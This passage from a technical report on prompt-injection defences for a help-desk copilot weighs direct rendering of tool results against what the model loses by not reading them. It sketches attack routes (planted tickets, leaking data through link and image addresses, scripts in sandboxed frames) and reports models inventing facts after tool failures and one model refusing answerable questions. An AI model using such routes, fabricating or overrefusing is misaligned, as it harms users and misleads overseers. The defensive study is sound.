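
| Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Show the text as escaped plain text, with control characters made visible | The words can still mislead the worker. |
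| Make a link clickable only if its destination is on an approved list | An approved site may pass the request on, and the worker can still copy an address by hand. |
| Load no remote images or other files automatically | If the worker chooses to load an image, its server learns that someone has opened the ticket. |
| Show who wrote each text | The worker may ignore the label, and a genuine customer's account may have been stolen. |
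| Put interfaces from other suppliers in sandboxed frames with a content security policy | A script inside the frame can still read what the frame displays. |

Approved lists need the most upkeep. Willison wants them to include only sites that will not let an attacker obtain the data, even from the site's logs or the header in which a browser reports the visitor's previous page. According to Ravia, Copilot's policy approved every address under teams.microsoft.com and sharepoint.com. Approving a whole domain also approves any service on it that fetches or forwards other addresses, and Varonis advises companies to check their lists for such services. A help desk could instead approve specific pages, such as its courier's parcel-tracking page, but it would have to update the list whenever the courier changed its site.

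Blocking all remote images would be inconvenient, because customers often send screenshots of a fault. The host can instead download each image when the ticket arrives and later show the worker its own copy, so the outsider no longer learns when the worker opens the ticket. But the host's server then fetches addresses that strangers chose, and one may point to a machine inside the company's network. Reddy and Gujral recommend that such servers refuse internal addresses and limit the size and duration of downloads.

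### Sandboxed frames in MCP Apps

A host that draws its own ticket table runs only code that its developers chose. With MCP Apps, the tool's server supplies the page that draws the table, so the host also has to protect itself from that page. Salomon and colleagues require hosts to display the page in a sandboxed frame, an isolated page inside the host's own. Model Context Protocol explains that code in the frame cannot access the host's page, cookies or storage and can only exchange messages with the host, which can log or refuse them. MCP Apps became an official extension in January 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) listed Claude, ChatGPT, goose and VS Code as supporting it. The documentation page *MCP Apps* also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot.

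The frame has its own content security policy. By default, the frame cannot connect to outside sites and can load images only from its own origin or from data inside the page. The server can declare outside sites in advance, but the host may refuse them and must block any that are undeclared. If a planted ticket contains a remote image, the browser therefore doesn't load it by default.

These measures protect the host, but they do little to stop text in a ticket from attacking the interface. The default policy allows scripts written directly into the page because many interfaces arrive as a single file with their code inside. If the interface's developer forgets to escape the ticket descriptions, the browser can't distinguish the outsider's script from the developer's and may run both. The outsider's script can then read all 40 tickets in the frame, although it can't read the rest of the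 chat or connect to an undeclared site.

The script can also send the host any message the interface could send. For example, it can ask the host to open a link in the user's browser, with ticket data in the link's address. Salomon and colleagues expect hosts to open these links but allow them to refuse, for example because of a security policy. A careful host would check the destination against its approved list and show the worker the full address first. Other messages can call the server's tools or put text in the model's context, so one missing escape could also make prompt injection possible again.

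Servers must declare their interfaces in advance and send the data separately, so a host can inspect the page before any ticket arrives. Inspection may reveal a deliberately malicious page, but a missing escape in an honest developer's code is easier to overlook. Declared sites also need checking. A developer might declare a site to load fonts or images, but Anthropic warns that the same declaration lets the site supply scripts. The site can also receive private data in the address of an image request, as the Teams and Bing services did.

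A developer can test for missing escapes by adding a harmless HTML tag, such as a bold tag, to each field that an outsider can write in the test ticket. If the tag appears on the screen as text, the renderer has escaped that field. If the text turns bold, the renderer has interpreted the tag and might also run a script. The developer should repeat the test in every view that shows the field, including the table, the detail card and any export, because each may use different code.

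## Tasks the copilot can no longer do

What direct rendering costs depends on what the help-desk worker asks for.

A display task only shows the data, as in "Show open tickets". A fixed operation applies a rule that ordinary code can follow, as in "Sort by date" or "Count by status". The model puts the rule in its tool call, and the code applies it without the model reading the tickets. A judgement task, such as "Which is most urgent?" or "Close the duplicates", depends on what the tickets mean, so a person or a model has to read them.

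| Request | Kind of task | What happens with direct rendering |
|---|---|---|
| "Show today's open tickets" | display | works as before |
| "Sort them by date" | fixed operation | works as before |
| "Count them by status" | fixed operation | the counts appear on the screen, but the model cannot comment on them |
| "Find the ones about refunds" | judgement, though a word search gets close | finds "refund" but misses "I want my money back" |
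| "Which is most urgent?" | judgement | fails unless a field records urgency |
| "Close the duplicates" | judgement | code can close exact copies only |
| "Draft a reply to ticket 4127" | judgement | the model can offer only a standard template |

### Writing a better query in advance

A model can turn part of a judgement task into a fixed operation by writing down its criteria before any data comes back. Asked for the most urgent ticket, it could send the database this query:

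```sql
SELECT ticket, opened, customer, description
FROM tickets
WHERE status = 'open'
ORDER BY
  CASE WHEN LOWER(description) LIKE '%cannot log in%'
         OR LOWER(description) LIKE '%charged twice%'
       THEN 0 ELSE 1 END,
  opened;
```

The query puts tickets containing either phrase at the top, oldest first. A good model could list 50 such phrases, including misspellings and translations, but the query would still miss a customer who writes "your update has stopped every till in my shop", and it would promote one who writes "I cannot log in, but it can wait". An outsider who guessed the phrases could also move a ticket up the table, though that does little harm.

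Better fields help more than longer lists of phrases. If the database records the reply deadline from each customer's contract, the model can sort by deadline, which may be more reliable than using any model's impression of the descriptions. A help desk can also add a "type of problem" menu to its contact form, although customers may choose the option they think will get the fastest answer.

Duplicates are harder to handle because mistakes do more harm. Code can match tickets with the same customer and wording, or compare embeddings and treat close matches as duplicates. But two branches of a shop may each write "Printer not working" about different printers, and one customer may describe the same fault twice in different words. A crude rule is acceptable for sorting a table, where the worker can still see every ticket, but much less so for closing tickets. The host might therefore list the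 likely pairs and let the worker choose.

### Data dependence

Costa and colleagues define the limit formally. In their model, a task consists of the user's request, the available tools and a set D of possible states of the data. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that would solve the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence solves it in every state:

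⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-dependent if the correct actions depend on the contents of the data the copilot retrieves. "Show open tickets" is data-independent, because the copilot should list and display the tickets whatever they contain. "Close the duplicates" is data-dependent if the copilot can only close tickets by number, because the numbers to close, such as 4127 and 4130 today, may be different tomorrow.

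Whether the copilot can do a task depends on its tools as well as the request. If a developer adds a tool that finds and closes exact copies, one call to it handles a narrow version of "Close the duplicates", whatever state the data is in. This moves the decision into code, which works only for decisions that someone can express as a rule.

A copilot with direct rendering and no quarantined model can do neither of two tasks that Costa and colleagues give as examples. The first is to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague. This task has the same steps every time but still requires reading the emails, so an agent can plan all the steps in advance only if a quarantined model writes the summary. The second is to check the emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event only if there is one, so the steps themselves depend on the content of the emails.

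### A file assistant and a database agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the same loss in two of their case studies. The first covers an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. Users might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, sort their downloads into categories, or use an online service to identify the songs in a music folder and rename them by artist and title.

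With unrestricted access to the command line, a model could in principle do all three. But any file it read might contain instructions, and it might delete files by mistake even without an attacker. The action-selector version limits the model to predefined commands and never shows it any data. They conclude that this design moves most of the work to whoever writes the commands and "mostly loses the benefits of an LLM's fuzzy search abilities".

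The defence affects the three requests to different degrees. A command can find PDFs with "tax" in the name or text, but it will miss a scanned letter from the tax office called `scan_0042.pdf`. Code can easily sort downloads by file type but not by subject. Renaming the songs needs no judgement, because code can send each recording to the service and put the two returned fields into the file name.

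Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the model reads results but commits to a list of commands beforehand. It is hard to use when the choice of one command depends on the result of another. It is also less secure, because an attacker could use a planted instruction to copy private files to a public network drive through permitted search and move commands.

The second case is an agent that answers questions from databases. It writes and runs an SQL query, then analyses or charts the result with Python code. In the unrestricted version, the model reads the result and keeps revising its queries and code until it decides it has enough to answer the question. In the safer version, only the generated code processes the data.

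The safer agent can still write a query and produce an analysis or chart, so it could handle the paper's example request for the distribution of salaries in a department. But it can no longer judge whether the data is enough to answer the question. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks which of two products has the better sales outlook. If one product has only two months of sales on record, a model that saw the result might look for older records under a previous product name. The safer agent would draw the chart anyway, and the user would have to notice the gap.

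### What seeing the results is worth

Research on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query, gives some idea of how much is lost. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model's query returns the same data as a reference query.

*ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of one small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One version reasoned before writing a query but couldn't use the database. The other could run trial queries as it reasoned, and after each one it saw either an error message or the column names and up to three rows. The training otherwise differed only in the prompt and a reward for useful exploration.

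| Test | Without trial results | With trial results |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development set | 60.8% | 63.4% |
| Spider, development set | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Spider, test set | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Spider-DK, which needs knowledge of the subject | 74.6% | 79.3% |

The gains were largest on the hardest questions, at 6.2 percentage points on BIRD and 11.5 on Spider's development set. Showing the model eight rows instead of three hardly changed the overall BIRD score.

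Error messages may explain much of the improvement. On BIRD, syntax errors fell from 4.5 to 1.9 per cent, a drop as large as the whole gain in accuracy if both figures are percentages of all questions. A model also has to learn to use feedback. Before training, the version with trial queries did slightly worse on BIRD and scored 37.0 per cent on Spider's test set, against 78.3 per cent for the version without them.

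Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS-SQL*, found a similar effect. Their trained query writer scored 62.78 per cent on BIRD with a single turn. It solved 44 more questions when it could interact with the database over several turns, a gain of 2.89 points. A separate model that compared several attempts and chose the best produced a larger gain of 8.54 points. That model reads the record of each attempt, including what the database returned, so direct rendering would rule it out as well.

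Much of what a query writer needs is in the schema rather than the rows. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, gave agents a business vocabulary for each database but hid the real table and column names. Adding a tool that looked up those names raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on a set of BigQuery databases by 24.9 points. The lookup tool returned no rows, but agents that used it did better in all eight settings than agents with a translation tool that returned SQL and a few preview rows. The translation tool had other weaknesses, so this does not show that the rows were useless. Still, a help desk can give its model the full schema without showing it any tickets, as long as no outsider wrote the column names.

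Access to the data also helps a model detect when a question has two meanings. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for "$150 wellness programs and day spas", where the price may apply to both or only to the programs. They scored systems from 0 to 1 on how completely and precisely each system found the valid readings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.610 with the whole database in its context and 0.548 with only the schema.

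Their own system lost less, falling from 0.729 to 0.679. It writes a query for each reading, runs them all and uses code to discard any reading whose query returns the same data as another's. In the spa example, one query returns two rows and the other six. A model then reads both results and writes a question for the user. A host with direct rendering could keep the comparison in code and display the two tables side by side in place of the model's question.

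Results can also mislead a model. *BASIL-W* (Roy, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) found that models choosing between candidate queries after seeing their output often treated partial output as complete. A model that saw only the first five tickets might conclude that nobody had asked for a refund. Labelling each output with what the query had covered, and telling the model to consider the label, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on Spider from 85.98 to 88.50 per cent. Unsupported claims that something was absent fell from 12.0 to 4.3 per cent.

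These accuracy scores measure only part of what is lost with direct rendering. Every question in the tests has a reference query, so each is a display task or a fixed operation, and the loss of two or three points comes from writing the query without feedback. The tests leave out requests such as "Which is most urgent?" because they have no reference query.

### Repairing a failed query

In *SERL-SQL* (2026), the database agent's prompt lists three signs that a query may be wrong: an error, an empty result and an unexpected result. A fixed-form acknowledgement can report an error or an empty result. If the worker asks for tickets from the Northgate branch but the database lists it as "North Gate", the model can try another spelling after it receives "empty".

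The copilot cannot recognise an unexpected result. If the query misreads the date format and returns 40 tickets from last year, the model still receives "40 tickets displayed". Only the worker can see that the dates are wrong.

Telling the copilot only that an error occurred may not be enough for it to make a repair either. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) compared different amounts of feedback for agents that use chip-design software. Agents told only whether a step had passed or failed used more resources than agents with full feedback, because they had to guess what was wrong.

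The host can often safely give the model more detail than a fixed message contains. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model asked for a table called "fprm", received an error and corrected the name to "frpm". That error depended on the query and the schema, not on any row of data. A host can check each query against the schema before running it and send the model any errors from that check in full. Once the query has run, the host should go back to a fixed message.

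Even a detailed error message does not guarantee that the model will fix its call. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six of the small models tested became more likely to write a failed call again after seeing it fail. When each model wrote its most probable output, it repeated the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript, so a clearer error message would have made little difference.

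### Chained tool calls and follow-up questions

Many requests use one tool's result as another tool's input. "Send an apology to whoever opened the oldest ticket" requires the copilot to find the ticket, look up the customer and send an email. With direct rendering, the ticket goes only to the screen, so the model has no customer number to put in the next call. The developer can write one tool that does all three steps in code, or the worker can click the row and have the host pass on the ticket number, which the help-desk software assigned.

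Neither solution works when the next step depends on what the ticket means. For example, "Forward billing problems to accounts and answer the rest" requires deciding whether each ticket is about billing. If the contact form has a menu that includes "billing", code can decide. Otherwise the worker has to.

The copilot can still handle some follow-up requests. Its query is still in its context, so it can respond to "Only the ones from this week" by adding a condition and running the query again. It can handle "Open the third one" if the host keeps track of the order of the rows. But it cannot answer "Why is that customer so angry?" because it cannot see the ticket, and the worker, who can see it, may assume that the copilot can too.

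*Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) points out that people often refine a request after seeing the first result. Because the model doesn't see the results, a worker who notices that many tickets mention the same update has to tell the model before it can search for that update.

### AgentDojo's tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used to test many of the defences described earlier, also shows how often an agent has to read untrusted data. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A program for each task checks the agent's answer and any changes to the simulated data. The benchmark pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a given account, to make 629 security tests. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an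 attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

Several of the tasks sort easily into the three kinds.

| AgentDojo task | Kind of task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many appointments the user has today | display or fixed operation | the user can look at the calendar, or code can count |
| Add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages | fixed operation | code can count messages |
| Book the cheapest of the top-rated hotels in London | fixed operation, if price and rating are number fields | code can sort by both |
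| Summarise the descriptions of a day's appointments | judgement | the descriptions are free text |
| Invite Dora to Slack with the email address on her website | judgement | the page may contain several addresses |
| Pay the bill in a text file | judgement | the file can state the payee and amount in any wording |

Costa and colleagues published a transcript in which their agent completed the task with Alice while seeing placeholders instead of channel names and messages. It counted the placeholders in each channel, found an empty channel and gave that channel's placeholder to the tool that adds members. A host that used direct rendering would need one tool to do both the counting and the adding.

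Costa and colleagues also classified all 97 tasks. The numbers below follow from the percentages they give.

| Environment | No model has to read untrusted data | A quarantined model can do the reading | The next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| **Total** | **26** | **51** | **20** |

About a quarter of the tasks (26 of 97) need no model to read the untrusted data. Direct rendering alone would probably cover fewer, because some of the 26 involve passing a stored result to another tool. But a developer could write new tools for some of the other 71, such as one that sorts hotels.

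The same researchers tested an agent that could pass untrusted results to other tools but not read them. With GPT-4o, it completed an average of 47 per cent of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84 per cent for an ordinary agent. Some of its successes were guesses. When asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only payment made on 1 January without seeing what the payment was for. Debenedetti and colleagues found a related limit when they had a model choose its tools before reading any data, a defence that failed when one tool's result determined what the agent had to do next.

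### How many requests are plain lookups

The loss would be small in practice if AgentDojo's tasks are unusually difficult and office workers mostly want to see a list, a total or a chart. This is plausible but untested, because public counts of what employees ask their copilots are hard to find.

Yang and colleagues' results give it some support. With a single turn, their query writer scored about 96 per cent of what it scored with several, so for questions that a query can answer, the model's first attempt is usually as good as its later ones. But the results don't show how many questions a query can answer.

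A copilot that handles nine requests in ten may still fail to answer at least one request in many conversations. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes the database conversations that companies have in practice as "overwhelmingly sequences of related questions". If nine requests in ten were lookups and each request were independent of the others, a conversation of five requests would have a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one that needs judgement. Real requests are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

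The remaining requests may also be the ones for which the company bought a copilot. Ordinary help-desk software already has buttons for sorting and filtering tickets. A copilot makes this easier, particularly when a request combines several conditions, but workers could manage without it. They have no such button for finding customers who are about to cancel. Before choosing direct rendering, a company could count how many of a few hundred requests from its own logs fall into each of the three kinds.

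### Whether stronger models reduce the loss

For fixed operations, better models should have less need to see tool results, because they write a correct query at the first attempt more often. Training can help with this. *Progress-SQL* (2026) reports that accuracy rose as a model's number of turns increased from one to four, but also that models trained with feedback over several turns made fewer structural errors when later given only one turn and no feedback. A company could therefore train a model on made-up tickets, where reading the results is safe, and withhold the results from it in daily use.

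There may also be less to gain from feedback. According to Khoeurn and colleagues, QUVI, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15 per cent by February 2026 on a version of Spider 2.0, a test built around large company databases. QUVI could see preview rows, so its score is not evidence of how well it would do without them. But on a test like that, feedback can account for only a small part of the remaining errors.

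For judgement tasks, direct rendering gives up more as models improve, because a stronger model could do more with the tickets if it read them. An early copilot might have produced a rough ranking of the 40 tickets. A better one might notice that six customers with unrelated complaints all installed the same update the day before. With direct rendering, the copilot can do neither. Better planning helps only if the model knows what to look for, and it has no reason to write a query about an update that nobody has mentioned.

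In Costa and colleagues' tests, better reasoning did not make up for missing data. When they replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, the ordinary agent's average stayed at 84 per cent. According to their tables, the average for the agent that could not open untrusted results fell from 47 to 18 per cent, although their discussion describes o1's results more favourably. The fall is probably because o1 guessed less often. Their instructions told the agent to stop if it needed to inspect hidden data, and a model that does so loses the points GPT-4o gained by lucky guesses. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but a newer model would still have to either guess or stop.

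## What users gain and lose by reading the data themselves

When a copilot cannot work out which ticket is most urgent, the worker has to find it in the table. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the answer's fidelity (how well it matches the data), its relevance (how well it answers the user's question), and the effort it requires (how much the user has to read).

Suppose ticket 4112 comes from a shopkeeper whose tills have all stopped working, and the worker asks, "Which is most urgent?"

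| What the worker sees | Fidelity | Relevance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of all 40 tickets | every row matches the tool result | contains the answer but does not pick it out | about 1,800 words |
| The same table sorted by reply deadline | every row matches the tool result | good if deadlines reflect urgency | perhaps the first few rows |
| One sentence naming 4112, from a model that has read the tickets | usually good, but errors are hard to see | answers the question | one sentence |

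The word count is based on 60 tokens per ticket and about three-quarters of a word per token. At 240 words a minute, the worker would need seven and a half minutes to read everything, though skimming is faster. If the worker had asked only to see the open tickets, the table would do well on all three properties.

A renderer can still make mistakes, such as cutting off long descriptions or showing times in the wrong time zone. But these bugs affect every ticket in the same way, and a developer can test for them, whereas a model may misreport a ticket in one answer and get it right in the next.

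### How often models misreport what they read

A short answer from a model can contain several claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about the deadline. The user has to trust that the agent searched the mailbox, that the search returned three emails, and that the emails are about the deadline. With direct rendering, the user sees the three emails.

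Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported statements, measures how often models include them in summaries. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and tells it to use only the information in the article. In results from late 2025, Vectara's detector found unsupported content in 3.3 per cent of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 13.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and above 10 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer articles led to more errors. Flash-Lite is a small model but did better than several much stronger ones, so general ability does not guarantee a faithful summary.

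Vectara's percentages depend on an automatic detector, and *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors of this type perform poorly on difficult, hand-checked summaries. Because the detector checks for unsupported statements, a summary that leaves out ticket 4112 could still pass.

Human reviewers have found similar faults. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had people score 51 summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, and the numbers in the summaries were often imprecise or wrong.

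Models also make errors when they read tables. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted responses that cited a wrong value or left out a required one. In one example, a model listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October. On a set of questions about tables, the share of responses with at least one such error ranged from 5.7 per cent for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Telling one model not to omit or miscite anything reduced its rate only from 14.0 to 12.5 per cent. These percentages include slips in reasoning, and almost half of that model's faulty responses still reached the right answer.

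A statement can also be false even when every value in it is real. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four models for statements about 15-row tables using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Nearly every statement referred only to things in the table. Yet only 48.7 per cent of the statements from the smallest Llama model were true, compared with at least 90 per cent from the two GPT-OSS models. A help-desk copilot could make the same mistake by reporting that most tickets are about billing when only 15 of the 40 are.

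*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what a copilot does. The study tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real JSON results from services such as hotel booking and product search. The best models answered about 77 per cent correctly. For filtering and for calculations over several records, every model did better by writing code to process the JSON than by reading it and answering directly. Having software count tickets by status may therefore be more accurate, as well as safer, than having a model count them. However, the code was most accurate when the model had also seen the data. In one case, the schema described prices as text but did not show that each began with "USD".

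These error rates probably overstate the risk for the 40 tickets. The JSON results averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, several times the length of the ticket list, and all these studies used models smaller or older than the best of late 2026. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) found that most models were highly faithful to long texts under ordinary instructions. Stricter instructions not to make things up made most of them almost perfectly faithful, but ChatGPT-5-mini achieved this by refusing to answer questions it should have answered.

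### An accurate copy of wrong data

A table that copies the tool result exactly can still contain false information. If the database has the wrong reply deadline for ticket 4112, the table shows the wrong deadline. It also reproduces whatever an outsider typed, including lies.

A model that reads the result might notice something odd, but it often does not. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with plausible but false results from three kinds of tool. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every kind of tool, and 68 per cent of the time for web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning or wrote down the correct answer. A model that reads the result would therefore catch some errors that the worker would have to find alone under direct rendering, but the worker could not rely on it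 to do so.

People's own checks can be light too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. In 52.8 per cent of the accounts, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They inspected the output in 22.5 per cent, read the code in 19.4 per cent, and compared the output with a known result in only 7.5 per cent. A query that leaves out half of today's tickets still runs without an error and produces a believable table. The host can make this mistake easier to spot by printing the query's conditions above the table in plain words, such as "Open tickets received on 5 December, oldest first". Code can generate that line from the query without any model reading the tickets.

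### What people prefer to look at

People generally prefer structured displays to blocks of text, but the main studies tested interfaces that a model wrote.

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of answering about 100 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Human raters preferred a web page written by Google's model to an ordinary chat answer in Markdown 82.8 per cent of the time, and preferred the chat answer 13.9 per cent of the time. They also preferred Markdown to plain text 81.1 per cent of the time, so headings, lists and tables can make a large difference even without an interactive page. The raters did not have to wait the minute or two that a page can take to generate.

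In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), raters preferred the generated interface in 84 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7's text answer in 12 per cent. With GPT-4o's text, the figures were 69 and 30 per cent. Raters preferred the interface most often for data analysis and visualisation (93.8 per cent), and more often for detailed requests than for short ones. One participant preferred chat because most people already know how to use it.

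These results support showing tickets in a well-designed table instead of a long chat message, but they do not show that workers would prefer the table to a direct answer about urgency. In both studies, a model chose what information to present and how to present it, whereas a developer's ticket table looks the same whatever the worker asks.

Interfaces can also save users some typing. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), one agent retrieves database records, and another reads them and writes a form for whatever the user still has to decide. Someone changing a flight, for example, can compare the available flights and choose one on the form. In the researchers' survey of reviewers, the form reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. The agent that writes the form reads the records, so this is not direct rendering. But a help desk could get part of this benefit from a fixed table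 with tick boxes, because selecting three tickets is quicker than describing them in a message.

### Small screens and unfamiliar field names

A phone might show six tickets at a time, so the worker has to scroll through seven screens to see all 40. Comparing the second ticket with the thirty-fifth means remembering one while looking for the other. Developers often hide columns on narrow screens, which could remove the reply deadline, the only column that helps answer the question about urgency. The model can reduce this problem without seeing any tickets by naming the relevant columns in its tool call, so that the renderer shows them first.

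A copilot also helps people who do not know how the company's database is organised. A new worker can ask who has been waiting longest, and the model can translate this into a sort on the "opened" field. The worker has trouble again when the results contain headings such as `sla_due_ts` and values such as "P2". The model can explain the heading if the schema includes its meaning, and the codes if a developer has listed them in the tool description. It cannot explain why ticket 4112 has a blank in the `sla_due_ts` column. If the developer writes plain labels, the worker does not have to ask what the headings and codes mean.

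### Screen readers and speech

Blind users often read tables through a screen reader, software that turns on-screen content into speech or Braille. In *SweeperBot* (2025), a study of a tool for exploring 3D models, participants who knew the keyboard shortcuts found it easy to move around a table cell by cell. A participant with little experience of tables found them harder, because a screen reader presents everything in sequence. A chart drawn as a picture can be useless to these users unless the developer also provides the numbers as text. The model in an ordinary copilot could describe the chart, but with direct rendering it can't, because it does not receive the values.

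The renderer therefore has to do more of the accessibility work. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat interface tested with a blind co-author. The interface announces new answers as they arrive, gives each message a heading so that users can jump between messages, and labels each one "You said" or "Assistant said". A ticket table needs its own announcement and label, since neither the worker nor the assistant wrote it.

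*Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared reading source documents with asking a chatbot about them. Sixteen screen-reader users explored two fictional worlds, each described in 25 linked documents. For one world, they read the documents and touched raised diagrams. For the other, they questioned a chatbot that had all the documents in its context. With the documents, participants covered more material, formed a larger and more accurate picture of the world, and were better at applying what they had learned. Many still preferred the chatbot, and participants often believed they had learned more from it.

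The study did not test direct rendering, and its participants had to learn about a whole subject rather than find one fact. The raised diagrams may also have helped. Still, the study suggests that the effort of reading has a benefit that users underestimate. A worker who reads through the tickets may notice a pattern they would miss if they asked only for the most urgent one.

Users can't skim a table over a voice connection. At 150 words a minute, reading all 40 tickets aloud would take 12 minutes. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, 2025) describes an assistant that can answer a question with a chart, a table or a spoken explanation, but a worker who is driving can use only the spoken explanation.

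Software can speak a short summary even if no model has read the data. In *FACTS* (2026), a model receives only the table's schema and writes a database query and a sentence template. Ordinary software then runs the query and fills in the template. A support worker might hear, "You have 40 open tickets, and the oldest arrived at 9:12." The summary can include counts, times and other fields, but it can't mention that a shopkeeper's tills have stopped working unless the database has a field for that.

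### When the copilot comments on a table it has not read

After the host displays the tickets, it may call the model again to write a closing message. The model has received only "40 tickets displayed" but may still write that most of the tickets look routine. The worker has no reason to suspect that the model wrote this without access to the tickets' contents, and the correct table above the message makes the claim more believable.

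An experiment gives some idea of how often this might happen. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. In 14.1 per cent of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering. Under the same instructions, it never did this when the tool reported an error, but did so 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". When the tool reported success but the result lacked the necessary field, the condition most like an acknowledgement, the rate was 14.0 per cent.

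An acknowledgement is different from a failure, and a newer model may be less likely to invent an answer. But "40 tickets displayed" also reports success without supplying the facts, so the model has to infer that it cannot answer questions about them. Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent by requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer and telling it when to use each. A developer could apply the same idea by changing the acknowledgement to "40 tickets displayed to the user. You have not received their contents." This wording is still fixed, and it helps the copilot tell the worker that it cannot see the tickets.

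Some developers would prefer no closing message. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Control message after app tool call*, they complain that ChatGPT repeats, ranks and comments on products that their interface already displays. One found that the retailer Target's app instructs the model not to add commentary, and reported never seeing any under its product list. Others had given explicit instructions that did not work. The model had read the product data in these apps, so its comments had some basis, but they still gave users more to read. If the host ends the turn as soon as the table appears, the model can't repeat the data or make up claims about it.

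### Savings in tokens and time

At 60 tokens each, the 40 tickets take up 2,400 tokens. In an ordinary copilot, the host sends them again with every later model call, so over n calls the model processes 2,400 × n extra tokens. Ten calls add 24,000. If the worker requests a fresh list of 40 tickets each time and the old lists stay in the conversation, the total after ten calls is

2,400 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 132,000 tokens.

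With direct rendering, the host sends the model an acknowledgement of a few tokens in place of each list. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, avoiding 24,000 tokens saves about 7 cents per conversation, or $72 a day for a help desk that handles 1,000 such conversations daily. The saving is smaller if the model's provider charges less for text it has processed recently.

Hosts already keep long results out of the context to save tokens, often by storing them in files that the agent can search. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested one version of this with agents using a geochemistry simulator. The agents computed the correct value about as often as when the simulator's output went straight into the context, but they gave it as their answer less often. Leaving data out of the context may therefore make answers worse, even when the agent can read the data later.

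The worker may notice the time saved more than the money. If a model writes 60 tokens a second, copying out all 40 tickets takes 40 seconds, and writing a 150-token summary takes 2.5 seconds. A renderer can draw the table as soon as the database responds. LlamaIndex's *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools* presents the `return_direct` setting as a way to save time and to stop the agent from rewriting output that is already good enough.

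For the question about urgency, the worker loses far more time than the host saves. Even at five seconds per description, skimming 40 tickets takes more than three minutes, while reading a model's answer takes a few seconds. A worker who wants to be sure of that answer has to open ticket 4112 to confirm that the tills have stopped, which takes moments. The worker also has to read the other 39 tickets to check that none is more urgent.

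## Designs that let the model see part of the result

A developer who doesn't want the worker to read 40 tickets, or the model to read all of them, can let the model see part of the result. Designs that do this differ in which values the model with the tools may read and what it may do afterwards. Two useful test cases are "Which is most urgent?", which needs only an answer on the screen, and "Close the duplicates", which needs the copilot to act. Direct rendering handles both badly. In the examples below, the planted ticket is among the 40, and the most urgent is ticket 4112, from the shopkeeper whose tills have stopped.

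### Numbers and fixed categories

A model can safely read a value that cannot contain a sentence. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) apply this in a design with two models in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A quarantined model without tools reads the outsider's text and fills in a form for a privileged model that has tools. The form accepts whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. These choices can include dates and times. The form may contain several values, but the developer limits the length of any list of values so that an attacker cannot spell out a message in numbers.

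Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended version. No attack succeeded against the defended agents.

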